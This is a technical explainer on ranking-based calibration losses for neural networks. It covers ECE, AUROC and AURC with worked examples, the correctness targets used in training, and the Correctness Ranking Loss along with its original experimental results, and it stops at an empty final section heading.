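# Ranking-based calibration losses: training a model's uncertainty to follow the likelihood that it is correct

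## Calibration and ranking as two separate properties of confidence

Ranking-based calibration losses are training objectives that compare a machine-learning model's predictions with one another and push the model to be more uncertain about those it is more likely to get wrong. Researchers have tried them on image classifiers, language models, and systems that recognise emotions from faces and voices. They want models to do this because a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning that somebody can act on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that passes control to doctors when its confidence is low.

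A model's confidence can be a good warning of error in two ways. Its values can match how often the model is right, or they can rank answers that are more likely to be right above those that are less likely. A model can have either property without the other, and most of the confusion about these losses comes from treating the two as one.

### From logits to a likelihood of being correct

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. A neural network does this by computing one real number per class, the logit $z_k$, and then applying the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

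$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox give softmax outputs of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The prediction is the class with the largest output, cat, and the usual measure of confidence is that output, 0.66. Adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing, because only the differences between them matter. Doubling all three raises the confidence to 0.86, but the prediction is still cat. Because confidence can change without changing the prediction, it can be corrected after training, for example by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number.

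In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) measure confidence by the largest softmax output, the gap between the two largest outputs, or the negative entropy of all the outputs. Reversing the sign of any such number gives an uncertainty score, which is higher when the model is less sure. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, treat "confidence" and "uncertainty" as interchangeable apart from that sign.

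What should confidence track? For a given input $x$ the classifier's answer $\hat y(x)$ is fixed, but the true label $Y$ may not be. A blurred photograph may fit two animals, and a scan may fit two diagnoses. The correctness likelihood is the probability that the answer is right on that input:

$$\eta(x) = P(Y = \hat y(x) \mid X = x)$$

If 70 of every 100 patients with the same scan have the disease that the model names, the correctness likelihood on that scan is 0.7. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this quantity as the ideal by which to order predictions. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, point out that a real test set pairs each input with a label, so an evaluator learns whether the model was right on that input but not how likely it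 was to be right. Every measure below therefore has to work from whether each prediction was right.

### Ten predictions, measured three ways

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$$

where $\hat P$ is the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be right. The condition is on the confidence value and not on the input, so calibration is a statement about groups of predictions that happen to share a number. Easy and hard cases can sit in the same group.

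The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Ranking quality is about order. Moon and colleagues call a ranking perfect if, for every pair of inputs, one prediction has confidence no higher than the other exactly when its correctness likelihood is no higher. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it has a plain reading: draw one correct and one wrong prediction at random, and AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong predictions,

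$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{\text{pairs with the correct one higher}\} + \tfrac12\,\#\{\text{ties}\}}{n_+\, n_-}$$

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties get half credit, so a model with constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

A third measure, AURC, comes from selective classification, where a model may decline to answer. Keep only the $k$ most confident predictions and note the error rate among them; the area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of that error rate over all $k$ from 1 to $n$:

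$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

Lower is better. Take ten invented predictions, six of them right:

| Confidence | Outcome | Error rate down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 0.93 | right | 1/4 |
| 0.88 | right | 1/5 |
| 0.84 | right | 1/6 |
| 0.76 | wrong | 2/7 |
| 0.72 | right | 2/8 |
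| 0.65 | wrong | 3/9 |
| 0.61 | wrong | 4/10 |

With bins of width 0.1, the four predictions above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.75. The next three bins hold two predictions each. Altogether

$$\text{ECE} = 0.4\,|0.75-0.96| + 0.2\,|1-0.86| + 0.2\,|0.5-0.74| + 0.2\,|0-0.63| = 0.286$$

This score is poor, and it is also noisy because a bin with two predictions can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1. Real evaluations use thousands of predictions.

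AUROC compares each of the 6 correct predictions with each of the 4 mistakes, giving 24 pairs. The mistake at 0.95 outranks four correct predictions and the mistake at 0.76 outranks one, so 19 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. AURC is the average of the last column, 0.222.

Nearly two thirds of that AURC comes from the mistake at 0.95, because it is included in the running average from the third row down. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that, in a large population, AURC is an error rate in which each mistake has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with confidence no higher than that of the mistake. A mistake at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6.

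AURC also depends on the model's accuracy, so it doesn't measure ranking alone. With six correct predictions and four wrong ones, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.113. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking and call the remainder excess AURC (E-AURC), which is 0.109 here. E-AURC still depends on accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two models that each output one constant confidence and so rank nothing. E-AURC is 0.318 for the model with 20% accuracy and 0.178 for the one with 80%.

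AUROC is more firmly linked to the true likelihood of correctness, which nobody can observe. Pignet and colleagues prove, for two-class problems, that a score attains the highest possible AUROC exactly when it orders inputs by their true probability of misclassification. That maximum can be below 1. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a 0.9 likelihood of being correct, the other half have 0.6, and the model reports those numbers as its confidence. Its calibration and ranking are perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.70 because some of the 0.9 predictions are wrong and many of the 0.6 predictions are right.

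### How the two properties come apart

Moon and colleagues give the simplest case of calibration without ranking. On a two-class dataset with equally many positives and negatives, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. But every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence can't be used to tell which answers to trust. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that, even when the classes aren't balanced, any constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of 0.

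In the reverse case, a model again makes ten predictions, six right and four wrong, with a confidence of 0.99 on each right one and 0.96 on each wrong one. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction are in order, so AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.978 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.378 with bins of width 0.1, or 0.390 with finer bins that separate 0.96 from 0.99. AUROC can be 1 however unrealistic the confidence values are. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example in which the highest confidence is 0.009 and the others are below one in a billion, yet AUROC is 1.

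Both cases occur because applying a strictly increasing function to all the confidences preserves the order of the predictions. AUROC and AURC therefore stay the same, but ECE generally changes.

Calibration constrains ranking a little, so it is slightly too strong to call the two orthogonal, as Moon and colleagues do, or "fully orthogonal", as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) does. If a perfectly calibrated model outputs 0.9 on some inputs and 0.6 on others, it is right more often on the 0.9 group, so its AUROC must exceed 0.5. But calibration does not determine how well the model separates easy cases from hard ones, and a calibrated model may not separate them at all.

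Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions in real networks. Galil and colleagues measured 523 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Larger models in the DLA family of architectures had better ranking (AUROC) but worse calibration (ECE), while the reverse was true in the XCiT family. Choosing a model by one measure can therefore mean accepting a worse score on the other.

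### Which uses need which property

Suppose the ten predictions above are diagnoses, acting on a wrong one costs 100, and having a doctor check one costs 5. If the doctor has time for four checks, only the order of the confidences matters. The squeezed model gives its correct predictions 0.99 and its mistakes 0.96, so the doctor checks exactly the four mistakes, at a total cost of 20.

Without the limit, the clinic can decide each case by expected cost. The expected cost of acting without a check is 100 × (1 − confidence), so a check is worthwhile when confidence is below 0.95. The squeezed model's confidence never falls below 0.96, so the clinic checks no cases and the four mistakes cost 400.

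A model that outputs 0.6 on all ten cases has the opposite problem. It correctly predicts that acting without checking will cost 40 per case, and it correctly implies that checking every case is worthwhile. But if only four cases can be checked, its outputs don't help choose which ones.

Galil and colleagues make a similar comparison with two stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always outputs 0.95, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it outputs 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, so its ECE is 0.4 and its AUROC is 1. An investor who is free to skip trades would prefer B, since every trade at 0.6 pays off. They argue that ECE is a better guide than AUROC for a weather forecaster, who cannot skip days. Their conclusion that the choice of measure should depend on the application seems right. A user with labelled held-out data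 can also look up the error rate at each confidence level and turn a good ranking into usable probabilities, but this cannot make a constant confidence distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

### KL divergence, and the word "calibration"

Pairwise losses need nothing beyond the comparison of two numbers. The softmax-matching loss, which works on a whole batch of predictions, compares two probability distributions, and for that it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

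$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Let $P$ give two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and let $Q$ give them 0.5 each. Then $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 = 0.193$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.223, so the divergence is not symmetric. A loss can therefore use either direction or their sum.

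A ranking-based calibration loss is a term added to the ordinary training loss that penalises the model when the order of its confidences disagrees with the order of its correctness, pair by pair or across a batch. Authors use "calibration" for quite different things, so its meaning needs checking in each paper. In *RankMixup*, Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) present their method as "network calibration" and judge it by ECE, but they chose the margin in their pairwise loss to preserve the order of two confidences without penalising the exact gap between them. Moon and colleagues were careful to say that their loss targets ordinal ranking, but *ACLS* (2023) describes the same loss as a formulation of network calibration. In *REC-CBM* (2026), a system for grading open-ended answers, "ordinal pairwise concept calibration" is a logistic ranking loss on pairs of responses. Tellamekala, Amiriparian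 and colleagues (2022) introduced the softmax-matching loss discussed here in *COLD Fusion*, an emotion-recognition system. They define their calibration constraint as a high correlation between uncertainty and prediction error, which stays the same if every uncertainty score is halved.

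## How training estimates the likelihood that each prediction is correct

A ranking-based loss would ideally compare the correctness likelihoods of two predictions to decide which should get more confidence. Nobody can observe these likelihoods, so training instead uses a correctness target, a number computed for each training example that should rise and fall with the correctness likelihood. The usual targets are a single right-or-wrong label, the size of the prediction error, and the share of epochs (passes through the training set) in which the network classified the example correctly. All are noisy and lose much of their information when a network fits its training data closely.

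### A right-or-wrong label

The simplest target is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this target matches the likelihood of being correct, since about 80% of many predictions with a likelihood of 0.8 get a 1. For any one of those predictions, the target is noisy, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$.

Suppose two predictions have correctness likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, and each is labeled correct or incorrect. The labels rank them in the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and in the wrong order with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. In the remaining 58% of cases the labels tie and give no information about the order. Of the pairs that don't tie, one in seven is ranked wrongly. Over many pairs of similar inputs, the right order appears more often than the wrong one, but the network will learn it only if it can learn from what those inputs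 have in common.

*HSRM* (2026), a method for scoring a language model's candidate solutions to a problem, uses binary labels and leaves candidates with the same label tied. Its loss requires only that correct candidates score above incorrect ones, and it omits problems whose candidates are all right or all wrong. *ViLU* (2025) also uses binary labels, to train a separate module that predicts a vision-language model's errors. Earlier modules of this kind were trained to predict the size of the model's loss.

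### The size of the prediction error

The size of the error gives a finer scale. In COLD fusion, Tellamekala and colleagues use squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. Cross-entropy is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, so two correct predictions seldom get the same value. Cross-entropy is 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99, 0.69 when $p_y$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p_y$ is 0.01.

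Much of this extra detail comes from the network's own confidence, though. When a prediction is correct, $p_y$ is the confidence, so sorting the correct predictions by cross-entropy sorts them by confidence. If the uncertainty score also comes from the softmax outputs, the target mostly repeats the score's existing order. COLD fusion partly avoids this because its uncertainty score is a separately learned variance.

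With more than two classes, cross-entropy can also give a wrong prediction a lower loss than a right one. Suppose a right prediction has probability 0.3, with the other 0.7 spread thinly over many classes, and a wrong prediction has probability 0.5, with 0.45 on the recorded label. Their cross-entropies are 1.20 and 0.80. *$TCP_\alpha$* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that with $K$ classes, a right prediction can have any probability $p_y$ on the recorded label from $1/K$ upwards, and a wrong one can have any $p_y$ below 1/2. Values between $1/K$ and 1/2 can therefore belong to either, and this range widens as $K$ grows.

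Their alternative gives every right prediction a target of 1 and every wrong one

$$\frac{p_y}{\hat p + p_y + \alpha}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\alpha \ge 0$ is a penalty. This is always below $\frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0$, the wrong prediction in the example gets 0.47 and the right one gets 1. The separation is complete, but now all right predictions tie, however shaky they were. That suits the authors' purpose, which is to catch errors. It makes the number a poor estimate of correctness likelihood.

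Regression has no right and wrong predictions to count, so squared error is the natural target. A single example's squared error is very noisy. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and one input has twice the error variance of another, comparing one squared error from each ranks the inputs correctly only 61% of the time.

### The share of epochs classified correctly

Moon and colleagues estimate the likelihood that a prediction is correct from how often the network has classified that example correctly during training. They hypothesise that the probability of a correct prediction is roughly proportional to this frequency. If the network has classified an image correctly in 240 of 300 epochs, the target is 240/300 = 0.8. Keeping the count adds almost no computation, because training already produces a prediction for every example in every epoch. Huang, Zhong and colleagues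 (2025), in *Latent Distribution Decoupling*, use the same target in a softmax-matching loss for emotion recognition. Both groups cite two earlier findings in support.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define a forgetting event as a training example going from correctly to incorrectly classified. They check each example whenever it comes up in a training batch. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the examples had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 31.3%. The forgotten photographs tended to be ambiguous or to have unusual features.

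Forgetting counts were consistent across runs, with an average correlation of 0.89 between different random seeds. When the researchers shuffled the gradients to make the updates random, examples had at most two forgetting events and usually none. A forgetting count differs from the share of epochs in which the network classifies an example correctly, since an example that the network learns late and never forgets has a count of zero but a low share.

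Geifman and colleagues studied when a network learns different examples by following its confidence on validation images from CIFAR-100. On the 1% of images where the final network was most confident, the network was already right by about epoch 25, and its confidence levelled off around epoch 80. On the least confident 1%, confidence was still rising at the end of training. Within the more confident half of the images, confidence ranked predictions best at around epoch 130 and then got worse, until the final network was one of the worst. This is a good reason to use the history of training and not only its end point. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since they picked out the easy images by the network's confidence and not by how likely it was to be right.

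Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this more closely in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. They trained 2,000 networks at each of several training-set sizes to estimate how often a network gets an example right when that example is not in its training set. They then looked for statistics from a single ordinary training run that would rank the examples in the same order with less computation. Running averages over epochs, including the share of correct classifications, all correlated strongly with the held-out result. The average of $p_y$ did best, with a peak rank correlation of about 0.9. Forgetting counts did slightly worse and took longer to become useful.

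The training record predicts which examples a network would get wrong if it had never seen them. Jiang and colleagues' quantity is still not quite the correctness likelihood, because it averages over many networks for one recorded label instead of describing one network and the labels that the input might have had.

A high correlation over a whole dataset also allows many errors in individual comparisons. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed several such scores, including average accuracy over training and forgetting counts. Even when each score was averaged over five runs, the median example's rank differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3–10%) between one set of five runs and another. The ranks of hard examples varied most. A ranking loss normally uses scores from only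 one run, so only large differences between its targets are reliable.

Wrong labels distort the order more systematically. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network forgot the mislabelled images most often. Jiang and colleagues corrupted 25% of the labels and could find over 95% of the bad ones by taking the examples with the lowest running accuracy. This is useful for cleaning data but a hazard for a ranking loss, because a clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog" gets a low target, and the loss then pushes the network to be unsure about clear photographs of cats.

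### Why 300 epochs are not 300 observations

Moon and colleagues concede in a footnote that the share of correct epochs is not strictly a statistical estimate of a probability, because the results are not independent and identically distributed. If they were, 240 correct epochs out of 300 would give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of only 0.023.

Results from different epochs aren't independent, because the network changes little from one epoch to the next. If consecutive results had a correlation of 0.9, decaying geometrically over longer gaps, 300 epochs would provide only about as much information as 16 independent trials. The standard error would be 0.10, too large to reliably distinguish 0.8 from 0.7. All 300 checks also use the same recorded label, so if experts would split 70 to 30 over a scan, comparing the network with one expert's answer 300 times wouldn't reveal the split.

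The results are not identically distributed either, because the network improves. Here are two ways to reach 240 out of 300:

| | Right in epochs 1–60 | Right in epochs 61–300 | Target at epoch 120 | Target at epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0 of 60 | 240 of 240 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Example B | 48 of 60 | 192 of 240 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The network has been right about A for 240 epochs in a row and still gets B wrong one time in five. Both have a target of 0.8, because the early epochs, when the network was less accurate, lower A's target. At epoch 120, the loss would even train the network to be less confident about A than about B.

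Counting the early epochs can be defended. They lower the targets of nearly all examples, so they distort the values of the targets more than their order, and a ranking loss mainly needs the order. They also give different targets to examples that the network learned at different times. If training counted only epochs 61–300, A would have a target of 1, and so would every other example that the network had learned by epoch 60.

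### What happens when the network fits its training set

This saturation is the main weakness of all three targets. Moon and colleagues plotted the number of epochs, out of 300, in which a network classified CIFAR-10 images correctly. It classified most of the images correctly in nearly every epoch, and they call it meaningless to rank such examples against one another.

The problem grows as training continues. Suppose a network gets everything right from epoch 60 onwards. At epoch 100, each example's share of correct predictions can still range from 0.4 to 1, but by epoch 300 all the shares lie between 0.8 and 1, and their differences come from the first fifth of training. Binary labels stop distinguishing examples sooner. At a training accuracy of 99.9%, a random batch of 128 examples contains no errors 88% of the time, so no two examples in it have different labels to compare.

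Tellamekala and colleagues warn that their loss may collapse under heavy overfitting, since it depends on the prediction errors of the training examples. These errors never tie exactly, but they shrink towards zero together as the model overfits. The softmax of nearly equal errors is nearly uniform, and a model can match a uniform distribution by giving every input the same uncertainty.

What remains of the target also overestimates how likely the network is to be correct on new data. Toneva and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 4%, whereas a network that has memorised its training set can have a training error of zero. The difference is greatest on unusual examples. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on 90% of the data still did very badly on the hardest held-out examples, sometimes worse than chance. Once such an example is in the training set, the network can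 memorise it, and the example's record from then on looks like that of an easy one.

### Augmentation, held-out data and separate uncertainty heads

Tellamekala and colleagues try to prevent overfitting with data augmentation. During training, they randomly flip, rescale, shift and rotate the face images, and they warp and mask parts of the audio. The network can't memorise inputs that keep changing, so it still makes some errors during training. But these are errors on distorted inputs, and the network may make different ones on clean new data. The paper's ablation study removes parts of the loss but not the augmentation, so it doesn't show how much the augmentation helped.

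Held-out data give a more direct estimate of how often the network is correct on new examples, because the network has not fitted them. But there are few of them. At a 4% error rate, 5,000 held-out images contain about 200 errors, and each image gives only one right-or-wrong outcome, which is a noisy measure of the likelihood that its prediction is correct. The split also has to keep related examples together. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a small network, or probe, that predicts from a language model's internal states whether the model's reasoning will end in a right answer. The researchers split the data by problem, so that no problem appeared in both training and validation. On held-out problems the probe was calibrated even before temperature scaling, although it consistently gave some kinds of wrong answer higher confidence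 than others.

A confidence model fitted on held-out data can still do poorly if that data lacks the types of failure that occur in use. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares a confidence model fitted on development data with a hand-made rule, in a system that answers questions about company databases. On 37 test answers, the fitted model had an AURC of 0.436 and the rule 0.164 (lower is better). All 13 bad answers were to questions where the system should have asked for clarification. The development data contained only answerable questions, so the fitted model had no examples of this type of failure.

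The third remedy is to freeze the trained model and train a separate uncertainty head, a small network that reads the model's internal features and outputs an uncertainty score. The ranking loss then can't harm the model's accuracy, and the head can learn from data that the model has not fitted. Freezing alone does not reduce saturation. Singh and colleagues, whose frozen classifier identifies ragas in Indian music, stress that errors are scarce because the classifier is accurate, and that this remains true whatever target the head uses. Even so, using their head to reject the least confident 8% of predictions raised the classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, from 0.89 to 0.98.

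*SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of ranking losses in this setting. Its head sits on a frozen network that outlines organs and tumours in 3D medical scans, and it learns from binary error labels on individual voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. On three datasets it ranked errors better than ConfidNet, an earlier type of head that learns to predict $p_y$. On heart scans its AURC was $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for ConfidNet, and it rose to $16.8 \times 10^{-4}$ without the pairwise ranking term. Saturation is probably a milder problem here than in image classification, because each heart scan has about a million voxels, so an error rate of 0.5% would still leave about 5,000 errors to learn from. Fu and colleagues still advise setting aside labelled validation data for the head in real use.

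A head can only help if it uses information that the model's own confidence doesn't capture. Rabanser and Papernot test for this by checking whether any auxiliary predictor can identify the model's mistakes better than its confidence does. If none can, there is little ranking error left to remove. VGGT, a network that recovers 3D geometry from images, still has a lot of ranking error to remove. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) reports that VGGT fails on about 35% of the image pairs in a hard benchmark. Among pairs with similar confidence, VGGT's confidence was almost useless for predicting which would fail, but a probe could still predict this. The failure rate was 3.8% in the half of the pairs that the probe ranked as most reliable.

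Heads can overfit too. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, argue that heads like ViLU's learn the failures of one kind of data and transfer poorly. In their example, ViLU works on photographs of lynxes but gives high uncertainty to every cartoon lynx, whether the model is right or wrong. They replace the binary labels with graded ones, which depend on how serious an error is or, for a right prediction, on the gap in probability between the top two classes, so the target again includes the model's own confidence. They also update the method's statistics on unlabelled test data, and they report better results than ViLU's. When Singh and colleagues moved to a different collection of recordings, retraining the head on labels for 5% of it was enough to restore a clear separation between right and wrong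 predictions.

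## Comparing predictions in pairs

A pairwise ranking loss compares two training examples and penalises the network if its confidences do not follow the same order as the examples' correctness targets. Moon and colleagues introduced the Correctness Ranking Loss in 2020, using as the target the share of training epochs in which the network classified the example correctly. At least two other groups have since tested it against newer methods, so it has a longer record of testing than most losses of this kind.

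### The loss for one pair

For two training examples $x_i$ and $x_j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CR}(x_i,x_j)=\max\bigl(0,\;-g(c_i,c_j)(\kappa_i-\kappa_j)+|c_i-c_j|\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the correctness target and $\kappa$ is the confidence. The function $g$ is 1 if $c_i > c_j$, −1 if $c_i < c_j$, and 0 if they are equal. Its only job is to make the result independent of which example comes first. If $x_i$ is the example with the higher target, the formula becomes

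$$\max\bigl(0,\;(c_i-c_j)-(\kappa_i-\kappa_j)\bigr)$$

This is the gap in targets minus the gap in confidence, or zero if the confidence gap is the larger.

Suppose the network has classified one image correctly in 90% of epochs so far and another in 60%, so their targets differ by 0.30. If its confidences are 0.95 and 0.55, the pair is in the right order with a gap of 0.40, and the loss is max(0, 0.30 − 0.40) = 0. If they are 0.70 and 0.85, the order is wrong, and the loss is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 are in the right order but still give a loss of 0.20, because their gap is only 0.10.

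The term $|c_i-c_j|$ is the margin. Without it, confidences of 0.900 and 0.899 would satisfy the loss however far apart their targets were. Moon and colleagues also wanted the network to learn more from pairs with very different targets, since most of their training images had nearly the same target. The margin achieves this only in part. With targets of 0.80 and 0.79 and confidences of 0.70 and 0.85, the loss is 0.16. This is smaller than 0.45, but the loss changes at the same rate as either confidence moves, so it directly pushes the two confidences just as strongly. Target differences this small are mostly noise in a single training run, so some of these pushes go in an arbitrary direction.

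### Pairing and weight

A batch of 128 examples contains 8,128 possible pairs. To save computation, Moon and colleagues use only 128 of them, pairing each example with the next one in the batch and the last with the first. Each example is in two pairs per epoch, so if the batches are reshuffled every epoch, it is compared with about 600 others over 300 epochs.

They add the result to the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a weight $\lambda$:

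$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{CE}(x_i)+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\mathcal{L}_{CR}(x_i,x_j)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1 without tuning it. For a correctly classified example, cross-entropy is $-\ln\kappa$, which pulls the confidence $\kappa$ up with strength $1/\kappa$. Each violated pair in which the example has the lower target pushes its confidence down with strength $\lambda$. At a confidence of 0.9, the upward pull is 1.11, so with $\lambda = 1$ one violated pair nearly cancels it and two reverse it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two violated pairs would only slow the rise. This calculation covers only the direct effect on one example, whereas in practice all examples share the same network weights.

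Any of the three usual confidence measures can serve as $\kappa$. Negative entropy needs rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 first, because the margin is on that scale.

### When the loss is zero

The loss for a pair is zero when the prediction with the higher target also has the higher confidence, by at least the gap in targets. It is also zero when the targets tie, whatever the confidences are. Over many examples, the loss therefore pushes confidences into the same order as the targets and at least as far apart.

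The pairwise loss alone does not fix the absolute level of confidence. Suppose three examples have targets of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The loss is zero when the confidences equal the targets, but it is also zero when they are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, or 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. In the second case, every confidence is 0.2 below its target. In the third, the gaps between confidences are wider than the gaps between targets.

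There is one indirect limit, which comes from the fact that confidence can't exceed 1. If some example has a target of 1, its confidence is at most 1, and any other example $j$ must be at least $1-c_j$ below it. Its confidence can therefore be at most

$$1-(1-c_j)=c_j$$

If the ranking loss were zero for every pair, no confidence would be above its target. Confidences could still be too low, but cross-entropy pushes them up. Together, the two losses could therefore bring confidence closer to accuracy in a network that starts out overconfident, even though neither loss compares the two directly. In practice, confidence can still exceed accuracy, because training rarely brings the ranking loss to zero and the targets are themselves too high for new data.

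### The original experiments

Moon and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They trained three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet110 and DenseNet) on each dataset for 300 epochs and repeated each experiment five times. The table compares cross-entropy training with and without the ranking loss. Confidence is the largest softmax output. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, ECE is a percentage, and lower is better for both.

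| Dataset | Network | AURC, ordinary | AURC, with ranking loss | ECE, ordinary | ECE, with ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 7.10 | 6.78 | 5.20 | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 9.11 | 6.02 | 4.46 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5.15 | 4.92 | 3.20 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 77.33 | 71.83 | 19.81 | 13.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 87.24 | 73.59 | 16.58 | 11.52 |
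| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 71.75 | 61.77 | 12.67 | 8.59 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 5.97 | 4.47 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| SVHN | ResNet110 | 8.02 | 4.25 | 2.79 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 7.70 | 4.47 | 2.51 | 0.85 |

Both measures improved in all nine cases. The AURC gains for VGG-16 and DenseNet on CIFAR-10 are about the size of the variation between runs. On SVHN, AURC fell by 25% to 47%. Saturated targets can't fully explain this difference, since the networks were even more accurate on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

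Some of the improvement in AURC comes from better accuracy. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.1%, while AURC fell by 5.5 and excess AURC fell by 3.8. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from better ranking.

The same network gives the clearest comparison with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at test time and averages many predictions, 50 in this experiment. Dropout cut ECE from 19.8% to 3.4%, but AURC stayed at 77.4. The ranking loss cut AURC to 71.8 but reduced ECE only to 13.9%. Anyone choosing between the two methods by ECE would have picked dropout, which did not improve the ordering of the predictions. The network trained with the ranking loss would still need its confidences corrected before they could be used as probabilities.

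Dropout sometimes changed the ranking. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it had the lowest AURC of any method, 5.48. Across the nine cases in the main results, the ranking loss had the lowest AURC in six, although the paper's text gives the number as seven. The competing methods were dropout, a version of dropout that also learns how noisy the data are, and an average of ten snapshots of the network saved during training. The ranking loss needs only one prediction per input at test time, so it matched or beat these methods with much less computation.

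Moon and colleagues also tracked ResNet110's test results on CIFAR-100 during training. With ordinary training, the ranking got worse once the network began to overfit, as measured by its cross-entropy on test images. With the ranking loss, AURC kept improving even while the network overfitted slightly. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from regularisation, in which the extra term stops the network from fitting its training labels too closely.

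Their results with ensembles support the same conclusion. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five VGG-16 networks trained without the ranking loss had an AURC of 54.5 on CIFAR-100, far better than the 71.8 of a single network trained with it. Training all five with the loss improved this only to 52.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss didn't help ensembles on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to strong regularisation making the five networks too similar. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it improved AURC in eight of nine ensembles.

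The loss also helped networks detect images unlike anything in their training data. The researchers showed photographs from the Tiny-ImageNet collection to a ResNet110 trained on house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of house numbers. The network wrongly accepted 30% of the photographs after ordinary training and 6% after training with the ranking loss.

### Later tests by other groups

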